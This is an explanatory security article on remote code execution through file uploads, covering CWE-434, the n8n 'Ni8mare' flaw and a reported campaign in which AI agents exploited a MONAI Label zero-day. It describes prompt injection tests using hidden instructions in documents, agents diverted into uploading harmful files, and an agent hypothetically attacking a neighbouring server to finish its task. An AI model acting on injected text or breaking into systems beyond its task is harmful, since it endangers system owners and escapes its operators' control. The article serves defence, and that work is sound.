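# Remote code execution through file uploads by AI agents: validation, detection and sandboxing

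## How an uploaded file comes to run, and where an AI agent enters

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider gets a machine to run code they chose. File uploads are one of the older routes to it. If a stranger uploads a program to a website in place of a photograph, CV or invoice, and something on the server runs it, the stranger can do whatever the program's permissions allow on that server. Web developers have known about the problem for about twenty years, and there is plenty of published advice on preventing it.

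AI agents are a newer source of uploaded files. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output triggers actions such as reading, writing or sending files. Some agents have an upload tool, a function that sends a file to a server, a website, another program or a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what code inside it can reach). A file from an agent can end up running on the receiving system in the same way as a file from a person. But the agent chooses what to send partly based on text that other people wrote, and it often uses its owner's passwords and permissions.

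### From request to stored file

A file normally reaches a website inside a web request, usually in the multipart/form-data format. *Returning Values from Forms* (Masinter, 2015) specifies this format for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The request consists of parts separated by a boundary string. The part that carries a file has a short header followed by the file's bytes. The header usually includes a file name and may include a Content-Type, a label such as image/png for the kind of data that follows. If the sender omits the label, it defaults to plain text.

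The sender writes both the name and the label, and the format has no way to check either against the bytes, so a request can label a script as a picture. Masinter tells programmers who write receiving software not to use the file name "blindly", to disregard any folder path in it, and to prevent uploads from overwriting existing files. Masinter also warns that files may contain executable code. A programmer can ignore this advice, and the upload feature will still work normally until somebody abuses it.

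On the server, a program reads the name and the label, decides whether to accept the file, and stores the bytes. *CWE-434*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, includes an example in PHP, a common language for websites. PHP puts an incoming picture in a temporary location, and the site's script moves it to a permanent folder called "pictures", under the name that came with the request. The script never checks the file's type. If that folder is inside the document root, the part of the disk that the web server makes available to visitors, anyone who knows the file's address can request it.

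An uploaded file does nothing until a program opens it. That program might be the web server, a thumbnail generator, a search indexer or a colleague's word processor. Whether the file runs depends on which program opens it and how that program treats files of that kind.

### Write and trigger

OWASP's *Unrestricted File Upload*, a page from a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, splits the attack into getting code onto the system and then getting it executed. An upload feature helps only with the first step, the write, which places a file where the attacker wants it. The second step, the trigger, is an event that makes the system run or interpret that file. An attack needs both, so a defender who reliably prevents either one stops it.

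A flaw from September 2026 shows that storing a malicious file and running it are separate steps. Paid Downloads, a plugin for the website software WordPress, had an upload function that checked neither the sender's authorisation nor the file's type, according to an advisory in GCVE's *Unrestricted Upload of File with Dangerous Type*, a public list of vulnerability records. A visitor with no account could store an executable file on the server. Whether the attacker can then run it depends on the web server's configuration, which may have been set years earlier for unrelated reasons. On some servers running Apache, a settings file in the upload folder may stop anyone from fetching the stored files. Other servers ignore that settings file, so the attacker can request the upload and run it.

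The most familiar trigger is a web server that runs an uploaded script when a visitor requests it. According to MITRE, a PHP file can run this way without the execute permission that Unix typically requires to start a program, because the PHP interpreter is already running and only has to read the file. An extension such as .php can be enough to send the file to the interpreter. Some servers, including some versions of Apache, also act on an extension in the middle of a name, so a file whose name ends in an image extension may still run as a script.

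A program can also load the file when it starts. Many programs read settings, plug-ins or start-up scripts from fixed folders, and whatever is in those folders runs at the next restart, without any request from the attacker. Upload folders are seldom among them, so the attacker usually needs path traversal, which is a file name or identifier that makes the server write (or read) outside the intended folder. A second example in MITRE's entry, written in Java, has this fault. The server joins the path of its upload folder to whatever name the request supplied, so a name containing "../" can put the file outside that folder.

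A parser, the part of a program that reads a file format, can also be the trigger, because some formats contain instructions or stored objects that the parser acts on. In February 2026, CIRCL's *Unrestricted Upload of File with Dangerous Type*, another public list of vulnerability records, described a case in the discussion software my little forum. The attacker uploads a file that passes for a JPEG picture but is also a PHP archive. The file has no effect until the forum processes an image tag in a message, opens the file as an archive and rebuilds the objects inside it. This lets the attacker delete files of their choice. Processing a file can also lead to code execution, as when a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, ran code on a worker machine.

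Finally, a person may run the file by double-clicking it or opening it in a browser. Another GCVE record covers MaxSite CMS, website software that let any logged-in user upload web pages. A script in such a page ran in the browser of each visitor who opened it. This attacks the visitors more than the server, so it is not strictly RCE, but the visitors trigger it without knowing. An agent that opens or executes files as part of its work can also trigger an attack unknowingly.

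### The web shell

The classic product of an upload attack is the web shell. *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, describes it as software that a hacker deploys, usually on a victim's web server, and that can execute arbitrary system commands. The attacker sends commands by requesting the shell's address as a visitor would request a page, so the requests blend in with the server's normal traffic. The shell remains available after the original vulnerability is fixed, and attackers also use it to pass commands to machines deeper in the network.

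A flaw that GCVE published in September 2026 follows this pattern closely. It affects OrdaSoft's picture gallery, an add-on for the website software Joomla. The gallery's function for saving a watermark copied the uploaded file into a web-accessible folder under the sender's original filename, without checking its extension or contents. A user with management rights could upload a PHP script labeled as an image in the Content-Type header, then run it on the server by requesting its address. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity even though the attacker needs a privileged account.

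NSA recommends that web applications have no permission to write to folders open to the web. If the server enforces that rule, an attacker cannot put a web shell there, whatever the file looks like. Some applications then need to be reconfigured to save uploads elsewhere. Where that is impossible, NSA suggests software that blocks or reports changes to those folders. MITRE advises storing uploads outside the document root. An attacker can still upload a file but cannot trigger it by visiting its web address, because no address leads directly to it and the site has to serve it through a separate mechanism.

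Attackers place web shells on internal servers as well as public websites, and they don't always need an upload form to do it. NSA calls it a common misperception that only public websites are at risk, and internal servers often get their security updates later. This matters for agents because many of them work inside a company's network. *IR Trends Q4 2025*, from Cisco Talos' incident response team, describes an intrusion in which the attackers exploited a newly published flaw in an internet-facing server and then installed web shells. The flaw let them write files to the server without an upload form.

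### CWE-434 and how common it is

The weakness behind these cases is CWE-434, "Unrestricted Upload of File with Dangerous Type". MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts software flaws by type, whereas a CVE number identifies one particular flaw in one product. CWE-434 applies where a product lets someone upload or transfer "dangerous file types that are automatically processed within its environment". A server that stores a script which nothing will ever run does not meet this definition, because the script is never automatically processed.

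GCVE's latest count, on a page that includes the CWE update of October 28, 2026, is 6,652 records that refer to CWE-434. The number of distinct flaws is probably lower, because GCVE lists advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub alongside CVE records, and one flaw can appear in both. A record also does not show that attackers have used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation of either the OrdaSoft or the Paid Downloads flaw when it assessed them.

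MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) twelfth, down from tenth the year before, with four entries in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Path traversal, which is often how an attacker writes the file, ranks sixth with ten entries, and operating-system command injection ranks ninth with twenty. Unrestricted upload is therefore a steady source of serious flaws, though not the most exploited one.

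The December 2025 version of MITRE's official description of CWE-434 lists web servers as the only affected technology. The version of April 30, 2026, as CVE Find's *CWE-434 Detail* reproduces it, adds "AI/ML" but lists the weakness's prevalence there as undetermined.

### What an agent changes

A person uploading a file usually picks it from a folder, sees its name and knows which site it is going to. When an agent uploads a file, the model writes the file's path, name and destination address as text, and the upload tool carries out the request. The model bases that text on everything in its context, which may include web pages, emails, error messages and documents from people the agent's owner has never met.

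This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in outside content that the model later processes. The paper traces the problem to the way many services join their own instructions, the user's question and the document's full text into one prompt, with no firm boundary between them. The model then has to infer which sentences are instructions. If the agent has an upload tool, a mistake at this step can affect which file it uploads and where.

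The mistake is more serious when the agent has credentials. Upload services commonly accept files only from authorised users, and an agent working for an authorised user passes that check. For example, an attacker needs an account with management rights to exploit the OrdaSoft flaw, which did not itself involve an agent, and most outsiders do not have such an account. If the site's manager gives one to an agent, an outsider who can influence what the agent reads may be able to exploit the flaw without having their own account.

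An agent can also act on the file after the upload. If it can rename files, it can replace the safe name the server chose. If it can run commands, it can run the file itself, and storing the file outside the document root does little to prevent this. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits such products, describes agents that can create files and run commands, and calls sandboxing the most effective defence available.

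When an AI agent uploads a file, the receiving server still needs a way to run it. But one agent may now control the choice of file, the destination, the login and the trigger, each of which an attacker would previously have had to obtain separately.

### Three ways an agent comes to send a harmful file

An agent may send a harmful file because of prompt injection. Its user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a web page or the transfer of a report, and text written by a stranger diverts the agent from that task. Neither the user nor the owner wants the upload. Restricting what the agent may do after it reads outside material helps in this case, for instance by fixing the folders it can send from.

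An attacker may also direct the agent, either by running their own or by taking over someone else's. Defences against prompt injection do not help in this case, because the agent is following the instructions of the person who controls it. The agent can read the server's error message, change the file and try again many times, with little effort from the attacker.

The remaining possibility is that the agent attacks a system to complete its assigned task. Suppose a company asks an agent to retrieve a value from a test machine, and the agent finds that the quickest way is to upload a script to a neighbouring server. Nobody planted an instruction or asked for a break-in, but it looked useful given the goal and the available tools. The relevant safeguards limit the task itself, the credentials that come with it, and the outbound network traffic (egress) allowed from the agent's environment.

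The receiving server usually cannot distinguish these cases, because the request looks the same in each and may carry a valid login. A check on the file, or on what can happen to it afterwards, does not depend on knowing the sender's motives. This gives the receiving side a strong reason to do its own checking, however well the agent's developers have done theirs.

### Files sent to an agent and files sent by one

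Much of the discussion of "file upload attacks" on AI concerns files that people send to a model. Lian and colleagues tested such attacks in 2025 on seven chat services through their ordinary web pages. They hid one instruction in the middle of harmless text in a Word document, uploaded the document and asked for something generic, such as a summary. The instruction had four variants, which told the model to refuse the task, give an unrelated answer, send the user to another website, or disparage the document.

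Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two, Perplexity followed one, and ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. The instruction worked in 15 of 28 combinations. Newer models have since replaced these, and the researchers used only one simple wording per variant, so the figures don't show how often such an attack succeeds today. The mechanism is still instructive because no program ran in the ordinary sense, and a virus scanner would have been unlikely to flag a Word document containing an odd sentence. In a further trial, Grok 3 put a password from earlier in the conversation into a link it recommended to the user.

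When an agent instead sends a file, the receiving system may be a conventional server with all the triggers described above. The danger is that the file's code runs on that server, and the checks that matter are the ones made there. Sending files also creates a risk of leaks. Masinter warned in 2015 about automated scripts that fill in a form and send one of the user's own files to another address.

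A single attack can involve both directions. For example, a document sent to an agent can contain an injected instruction that makes the agent use its upload tool to send a second file to a server, which runs it. Scanning the document for malware would not stop this attack, but checking the second file might. An incoming file can also attack the agent's own environment directly if the agent executes it or opens it with a faulty parser.

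### The categories of check

OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* reviews the usual checks and says that no single technique is enough. A sender can easily fake the Content-Type header. Magic bytes, the fixed bytes, usually at the start of a file, that software uses to recognise its format, are also easy to fake, and they don't show whether the file is harmful. OWASP prefers an allowlist, which permits only named types, to a blocklist, which refuses only named types. More formal standards for upload checks exist, but most of their requirements fall into the categories below.

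| Category of check | What it does |
|---|---|
| Declared type | Compares the file's extension and Content-Type header with an allowlist. |
| Name and path | Replaces or restricts the file name and confirms that the file lands in the intended folder. |
| Content | Reads the bytes, starting with the magic bytes, to see whether they match the declared type. |
| Structure | Parses the whole file to confirm that it is well formed and has no unexpected parts, such as macros or nested archives. |
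| Malware scanning | Searches the file for malware signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns from known malicious files. |
| Isolation | Stores and opens the file in a place from which any code inside it can reach very little. |

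## How n8n trusted the declared content type

n8n is an open-source platform on which people build automations by linking boxes, called nodes, on a screen. One node might receive a form, the next might pass its text to a language model, and another might post the answer to a chat channel. Many people use it to build AI agents, and TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* gives a reported figure of over 50,000 downloads a week from npm, a library of JavaScript packages. An n8n server stores passwords and access keys for the services it connects, such as a company's Google Drive, customer records, payment system and OpenAI account. Someone who takes over the server can use all of them.

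In January 2026 the security firm Cyera published a flaw in n8n, CVE-2026-21858, and nicknamed it "Ni8mare". On some servers, someone without an account could submit a web form and eventually run commands. The attack exploits the way n8n handles uploads, without uploading a file.

### From a web form to a file record

A web request has its own Content-Type header, separate from the labels on any parts inside it. When someone submits a form with a file attached, the browser sets this header to multipart/form-data. The server needs the header to choose a parser, because a multipart body must be read differently from one in JSON, a text format for structured data.

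Attias (2026), who found the vulnerability, traces a request through n8n's code in *Ni8mare*. Requests arrive at webhooks, which are addresses where n8n receives outside messages. A function shared by all webhooks reads the Content-Type header. If the header is multipart/form-data, n8n passes the body to Formidable, a library for handling file uploads. Formidable saves each file in a temporary folder under a random path, so the sender can't choose where it goes. n8n then records the file's details, including its path, in the variable req.body.files.

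For any other Content-Type, n8n uses a general parser, which decodes the body and stores the result in req.body. n8n reads Formidable's records from req.body.files, which is a field inside req.body. If the sender's JSON has a "files" field, its contents end up there.

### The missing check

n8n's file-handling code takes its paths from req.body.files, which is safe only if the request really was a file upload. The chat trigger, a node that starts a workflow from a chat message, checked for this first. The Form node, which puts forms on the web, did not. It went through the records in req.body.files and copied the file at each path into permanent storage, where later nodes in the workflow could use it.

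Suppose a company collects CVs through such a form. An applicant's browser sends a multipart request, Formidable saves the CV at a random path, and the Form node copies it from there. An attacker sends JSON instead, with an invented file record whose path points to a file already on the server. n8n copies that file and treats it as the attacker's CV.

The header and body of the attacker's request are both JSON, so comparing them would not have exposed the attack. n8n needed to check that the form's address was receiving the kind of request it was built for. The security firm Miggo found that the patch makes three functions require multipart/form-data. One of them is the chat trigger's file handler, although the code that called it already made this check. With the check inside the handler, it will still run if a programmer later calls the handler from somewhere else.

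It would probably have helped if n8n had kept its file records in a variable that a request body cannot fill, or had used a path check to refuse to copy anything from outside the temporary folder. Scanning the copied file for malware would not have helped, because the file was n8n's own and harmless. Formidable's random paths didn't help either, because the attacker's request never reached Formidable.

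### From reading files to running commands

An attacker who can read files on a server still needs further steps to execute code remotely. Attias demonstrates them on an imagined company whose employees add documents to a shared knowledge base through an n8n form, then ask a chat assistant about them. The attacker submits a forged file record, n8n loads a local file into the knowledge base, and the attacker asks the assistant what the file contains. This requires no prompt injection because the assistant is meant to answer questions about documents in the knowledge base.

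The attacker then fetches n8n's database the same way, which in ordinary self-hosted installations is a file on the same disk. It contains the administrator's user ID, email address and hashed password. The attacker also fetches the configuration file, which holds the secret key n8n uses to sign login cookies, the tokens browsers send to show that a user has logged in. n8n builds each cookie from details in the user's record, so an attacker with the database and the key can make a valid administrator's cookie without learning the password.

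As administrator, the attacker creates a workflow containing a node designed to run operating-system commands, and n8n runs it. The write is the new workflow and the trigger is n8n executing it, and both are routine. Even without that node, an administrator can build workflows that use the stored credentials, so the connected services would still be at risk.

### Two months between report and publication

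Attias reported the flaw on November 9, 2025. n8n acknowledged it the next day and released a fixed version, 1.121.0, on November 18. The public advisory followed seven weeks later, on January 7, 2026. n8n's *Security Advisory* says the company waited to let customers update in their own time and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. In CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*, Attias says n8n probably also waited because it was busy patching more bugs.

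n8n upgraded the instances it hosts itself. People who ran their own servers had a fix available during those weeks but no public warning that they needed it urgently. Once the warning came, they had very little time. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) notes that another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, published a working exploit the same day. It combined Ni8mare with CVE-2025-68613, a flaw through which logged-in n8n users could run commands. For administrators who could not upgrade at once, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* suggested restricting access to public forms and webhooks, or taking the server offline.

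Ni8mare has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026) lists the ratings behind the score: the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and requires no account or action by a victim. These ratings describe an attack on a server where the flaw is exploitable, not how common such servers are. The record classifies the flaw as improper input validation rather than unrestricted file upload (CWE-434), so a search for CWE-434 would miss it.

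### How many servers were exposed

Published figures for how many n8n servers were exposed range from 76 to more than 105,000, mainly because they count different things. Cyera estimated that the flaw affected 100,000 servers but gave no method. Two weeks earlier, *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw* (Underhill, 2025) had reported a similar number for a different n8n flaw. Cyera's estimate may therefore reflect how many n8n servers were visible online more than how many had a vulnerable form.

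Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found more than 105,000 vulnerable instances out of over 230,000 on the Friday after publication, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By January 11 it counted 59,559, including 28,087 in the United States. Upgrades alone seem unlikely to explain a fall of over 40 percent in about two days, so Shadowserver may have changed how it counted. Censys, a company that also scans the internet, searched for n8n versions below 1.121.0 and found 26,512 hosts.

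A version number shows that the software is old, but not that the server has a form an attacker can use. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL*, which describes its scanning reports, warns that version-based checks can flag servers where the affected feature is switched off or a workaround is in place. It lists the check for CVE-2025-68613 as version-based, and the check for Ni8mare probably was too.

The lowest figure comes from *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), written for the security firm Horizon3.ai. King found more than 70,000 n8n instances on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but only 76 that showed n8n's chat component, which Attias had used to get the stolen files out. This test is too narrow, because n8n's advisory lists another way to get files out, through a form whose final page returns a file to the person who submitted it. Internet scans also miss servers inside company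 networks, where a company might well keep a knowledge base for employees. The number of exploitable servers was probably far below the version counts, but none of these methods measures it.

### The worst case and its conditions

Cyera called the flaw a "worst-case scenario" and stressed how much a single n8n server can hold. Rapid7 focused more on what an attack requires. It said the server must have a custom web form that accepts files without validating the content type, and that an attacker can then read files and, "in some cases", run code. n8n described an attack as theoretically possible under "specific limited conditions", where a workflow starts with a form and ends by returning a file.

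One of these conditions was wrong. n8n later corrected its announcement because forms without an upload field were also vulnerable. The attacker writes the file record by hand, so doesn't need the field. An administrator who relied on Rapid7's description and checked only forms that accept files could have missed a vulnerable one.

The attacker also needs a way to get the file back, and this condition is the stronger argument against the worst case. King tested a vulnerable version and found that a logged-in user could see the copied file, but n8n did not return it to the attacker by default. None of Horizon3.ai's customers had a vulnerable configuration, including those running old versions, and King concluded that upgrading probably shouldn't be a busy team's top priority. That advice is reasonable for a team that has checked its own workflows, but a team that hasn't would likely find it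 quicker to upgrade than to work out whether any workflow can return a file to a stranger.

Later evidence shows many attempts to exploit Ni8mare but little confirmed success. CISA recorded no exploitation on January 8. Shadowserver's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, logged attempts from January 27 and were still receiving them on July 20, when they recorded 53 connections. CIRCL reproduces an entry from another tracking service, dated February 7, that lists successful exploitation with 70 percent confidence. Exploitation is better established for CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that Lobstein's exploit paired with Ni8mare. Intel 471 reports that a botnet called Zerobot exploited it.

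### A logged-in user and a dangerous file

n8n disclosed another serious flaw, CVE-2026-21877, in the same week. Rapid7's *n8n:CVE-2026-21877* (2026) describes how a logged-in user with permission to create workflows could use the Git node, which works with code repositories, to write malicious files to the server's disk. The n8n service could then execute the attacker's code. The security firm Upwind, in Upwind's *CVE-2026-21858*, describes it as an upload of dangerous file types without proper restriction. This is much closer to the classic upload attack than Ni8mare is, because the attacker really does deliver a harmful file.

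Rapid7 lists the score as 9.9, slightly below Ni8mare's because the attacker needs an account. The flaw affected both n8n's cloud service and self-hosted servers. Version 1.121.3 fixed it, so servers upgraded only to 1.121.0 to stop Ni8mare were still vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-V364-RW7M-3263* (2026) lists disabling the Git node as a temporary measure.

Requiring multipart/form-data would not prevent this attack, because the attacker uses an n8n feature as intended and doesn't need to disguise a request. The useful controls limit what the Git node may write, where it may write, and who may create workflows. The account requirement is also weaker protection than it appears, because an attacker can first use Ni8mare to become administrator. Rapid7 includes CVE-2026-21877 among the flaws that can be exploited after Ni8mare. An attacker can also bypass the account requirement through prompt injection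 of an AI agent that can edit workflows.

### What a declared type can be used for

A server can reasonably use the declared type to choose a parser and to turn away requests that an address has no reason to receive. It cannot use it to establish what the bytes are. In this harmless example, a website expects a profile photo, and the header and body disagree:

```
POST /profile-photo
Content-Type: image/png

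Minutes of the March meeting
```

A suitable rule is to accept only PNG and JPEG, and only when an image decoder can read the body as the declared type. The request declares image/png, which is on the allowlist, but this rule would reject it because the body is plain text. Comparing the body's magic bytes with the declared type takes less computation than decoding the image, but is a weaker check.

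Declared content types are often wrong for innocent reasons. In *Issue with receiving images through webhook in binary format*, an n8n user describes sending an image from a web page with a header that had somehow become application/json, so n8n produced a JSON object instead of an image file. In a comment on Tulip's *Platform Release 373* (2026), a user of the factory software reports that it sent a PDF without its file extension and with a generic content type for binary data. A mismatch between a file's declared type and its contents is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though it is still a good reason to refuse the file.

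Format checks can also be too strict. A developer writing on philna.sh (2025) found that Langflow, another tool for building AI workflows, rejected uploads from a common JavaScript client because the client left out a line break after the final boundary. The standard does not require that line break, and the developer proposed a change to Langflow to accept requests without it. A server can require multipart/form-data without requiring details that the standard leaves optional.

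A file with a correct label can still be unsafe. GitLab's *CVE-2025-56265* (2025) records an earlier flaw in n8n's chat trigger, which accepted a crafted HTML file that could run the attacker's script in a browser. If such a file arrived in a valid multipart request, correctly labelled as text/html, it would pass both the check that stopped Ni8mare and a comparison of the label with the contents. To stop it, the chat trigger has to refuse HTML files or prevent browsers from opening them as pages.

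## How AI agents wrote outside MONAI Label's upload folder

MONAI Label is an open-source server for labeling medical scans with the help of AI models. It had a flaw that let an attacker choose where the server would write a file, rather than which file it would read, as in n8n. In September 2026, somebody gave a group of AI agents a list of university addresses and told them to gain control of a machine. The agents found the flaw, which nobody had reported, and used it to take over a university server.

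Amazon's threat intelligence team published the case on November 20. The flaw is now tracked as CVE-2026-133968. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reproduces the public record, which classifies the flaw as path traversal leading to remote code execution and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. As with Ni8mare, a search for CWE-434 would miss it.

### A campaign against universities

The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A user gives Cairn a starting point and an objective in plain language, and it coordinates several agents to reach the objective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), the operator supplied IP addresses of universities in East Asia outside mainland China and variations of the goal "obtain shell access", meaning access to a command line on the target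 machine, and the agents chose the methods.

Amazon could reconstruct this because the operator had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a password. Amazon's analysts found the server on September 10 and read the project settings, the operator's prompts and the agents' output, which covered about 48 hours of activity starting on September 8. KBY Technologies' *Amazon* cautions that almost everything known about the intrusion comes from Amazon's own account, with no independent analysis of the server.

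Most of the attempts failed. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a machine whose Redis database accepted connections without a password. They tried known ways of taking over such a database, then tried Log4Shell, a famous older flaw, on another service. They also mapped the internal network through a neighbouring database and guessed passwords for several services. In a separate run of more than six hours against a university GPU server, they collected about 80 real usernames from faculty pages and academic papers and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords without success.

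KBY Technologies concludes that the case doesn't show that agents are generally better than human attackers. That seems right, since the agents failed for 16 hours to get into a database that had no password. But these failures probably took the operator little effort, because the agents could choose each next step without a person.

### Eleven minutes to a file write

The agents did better against the machine running MONAI Label. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they mapped the application, found an upload feature and tested one of its fields for path traversal. About 11 minutes after they began mapping, they could write files to the server.

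Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) explains the fault using the maintainers' advisory. A request to store an image includes an identifier for that image. The server added a file extension to the identifier, joined the result to the path of its datastore (the folder where it keeps images) and copied the upload to the resulting path without checking that this path was still inside the datastore. The function for storing labels built its path the same way, from the image's name and a label tag.

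MONAI Label's login is off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could send such a request. Turning the login on helps against outsiders, but an account with the annotator role is still enough to exploit the flaw, and a laboratory might give that role to an AI agent that uploads scans.

The project's documentation warns that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet. Suriq points out that research groups often start it with a single command on a GPU workstation or a rented cloud machine, so the central IT department's routine updates can miss it. A university may not know that it is running a MONAI Label server.

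### From the write to a root shell

The agents gained root access, meaning full administrative rights, only in a session after those 11 minutes, and it needed a trigger. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects a Dark Reading headline that put this within the 11 minutes.

In that session the agents used the same flaw to write a file called sitecustomize.py. Whenever a new Python process starts, it runs a file of this name if it finds one in the folders it searches. The MONAI Label server was already running, so it didn't load the file. The agents then called the server's training feature, which, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), started a new Python process. That process loaded the file, and its code connected back to the attacker with a root shell.

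Training an imaging model is normal for this server, so the trigger would not have looked unusual by itself. Removing the trigger would not have been enough to prevent code execution. The advisory lists other ways to turn the file write into running code, including overwriting the application's own Python files, adding a login key for the attacker and creating a scheduled task.

The permissions of the server's account matter more. The Hacker News notes that the flaw lets an attacker write only where that account can write. The attacker's shell had root rights, so the training process evidently ran as root. If the whole service had run under an ordinary account that could not change program code or start-up files, the agents might have been able to damage the datastore but not run any code. The maintainers recommend running the service unprivileged.

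A malware scanner would probably have missed a newly written Python script. Checking that each upload was a readable medical image would have stopped this file but not fixed the flaw, because an attacker could still have used a valid image to overwrite a file elsewhere and break the service.

Reed also recommends an alert for new files in the places Python reads at start-up. However, CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who published the findings, warned that an agent that exploits a new flaw within minutes finishes before many security teams can assess an alert. To deal with this, Reed recommends automating the responses that staff can easily reverse, such as cutting a machine off from the network, and leaving irreversible ones to a person.

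### The evidence on who did it

Amazon has moderate confidence that a "Chinese-nexus" actor was behind the campaign, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, timestamps set to China Standard Time, and targets it considers likely to be of strategic interest to China. It has not named a group or accused a government. Reed considers the targeting the strongest evidence, because an operator can easily fake a language or a clock setting, but notes that the strategic interest is Amazon's inference.

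The choice of Cairn adds little to the case because anyone can download it. Reed describes a separate operator, documented by the firm Gambit Security, who used Cairn and other agents against online retailers. That operator compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees and stole more than 600,000 payment card records from two of them. Gambit found a financial motive and did not name a state.

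Amazon is more confident that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers used it before a fix existed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes Moses as having "high confidence" in this, because the project had no fix, issue or advisory for the flaw and vulnerability databases did not mention it. The agents are therefore unlikely to have looked it up, though somebody else could have found it earlier and kept it secret.

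The attacker may also have used the flaw to breach a second university. In a later session, the operator gave the agents a tunnel into that university's network, where the same software was running, and directed them at other machines there. Greig reports that the attacker used the flaw to get in, while Amazon only infers this from the tunnel and the shared software. The operator also directed the agents more in this session than in the first intrusion, when the operator set only the targets and the goal.

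Amazon did not name MONAI Label in its report. Reed is very likely right to connect the two, based on the maintainers' advisory, which credits Amazon's disclosure account, and the CVE record, which dates the first attacks to September 2026. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on November 23 but did not say whose attacks it had counted, so its listing may rest on Amazon's findings.

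### A fix without a release

The maintainers merged a fix into MONAI Label's public source code on October 19 but did not release a new version. Their advisory followed on November 18 and listed no patched version. On November 21, The Hacker News found that the newest package was still 0.8.5, from 2024. Version 0.8.6, the first with the fix, came out on November 22, and US federal agencies had until November 26 to act.

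MONAI Label's users had a public warning four days before they had a fixed version to install. n8n's customers, by contrast, had a fixed version seven weeks before they had a public warning. MONAI Label's fix had also been in the source code for a month before the warning, so anyone who read the code could have worked out the flaw. Without a fixed version, administrators could still protect themselves by blocking untrusted networks and turning on the login.

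Version 0.8.6 fixes a second path traversal flaw, in a feature that unpacked uploaded archives without checking the names of the files inside. Version 0.8.8, released on November 25, fixes two more critical flaws, so a server running 0.8.6 is still exposed.

Upgrading MONAI Label doesn't remove files that an attacker has already written. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) advises administrators to search patched servers for unexpected files outside the datastore. The search is urgent if the attacker wrote a start-up file, because Python may run it each time a new process starts, whichever version is installed.

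### How to check where a path leads

MONAI Label's fix makes each upload resolve to a location inside the approved folders, and rejects names that are empty or begin with a dot. The same check works for almost any upload feature:

1. Join the upload folder and the supplied name.
2. Resolve the result to its canonical path, which is the file's real location after the system has worked out every ".." and followed every symbolic link (an entry on the disk that points to another location).
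3. Confirm that the canonical path lies inside the upload folder, and refuse the file if it does not.

Suppose a server keeps uploads in /srv/uploads and receives the identifier ../../app/x. Joining the two gives /srv/uploads/../../app/x. Each ".." moves up one folder, so the pair leads from /srv/uploads to the top of the disk. The canonical path is therefore /app/x, which is outside the upload folder, and the server should refuse it.

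A program has to resolve the joined path before checking it, because the unresolved path begins with "/srv/uploads" and would pass a check of only its first characters.

Comparing text can go wrong even after the path is resolved. The identifier ../uploads-old/x resolves to /srv/uploads-old/x, which is in a neighbouring folder but still begins with "/srv/uploads". A program that checks only for those characters will accept it. The comparison has to use whole folder names, or at least include the slash after "uploads".

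The table applies both comparisons to the canonical path. In the last row, "shared" is a symbolic link inside the upload folder that points to /app.

| Identifier | Canonical path | Text begins with "/srv/uploads" | Inside the folder /srv/uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| scan1.png | /srv/uploads/scan1.png | Accept | Accept |
| ../../app/x | /app/x | Refuse | Refuse |
| ../uploads-old/x | /srv/uploads-old/x | Accept, wrongly | Refuse |
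| shared/x | /app/x | Refuse | Refuse |

The last identifier contains no "..", so it would pass a filter that searches names for those characters. It would also pass a function that normalizes the text of a path without checking the disk. The program has to use the operating system to find where the link leads. It should resolve the upload folder too, because if /srv/uploads is itself a link to another disk, the canonical paths of legitimate uploads won't start with /srv/uploads and the server will reject them all.

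A filter for ".." also fails when a name begins with a slash. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24486* describes this flaw in a Python library that handles uploads. The library used Python's standard path-joining function to combine its upload folder with the sender's file name. If the second part begins with a slash, that function treats it as a complete path and discards the first part, so the sender could choose any location the program could write to. The flaw affected only projects that had set an upload folder and chosen to keep the original file names, neither of which is the default.

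Servers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the file name themselves, as n8n's upload library does. A server that needs to keep the sender's identifier can store it in a database and save the file under a random name, so that the identifier never becomes part of a path.

The canonical path check doesn't examine the file's contents or prevent one upload from replacing another in the same folder. A file in the right folder can also be dangerous if a program reads settings from there. MONAI Label's rule against names beginning with a dot may help, since settings files often have such names.

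### The same flaw in other AI software

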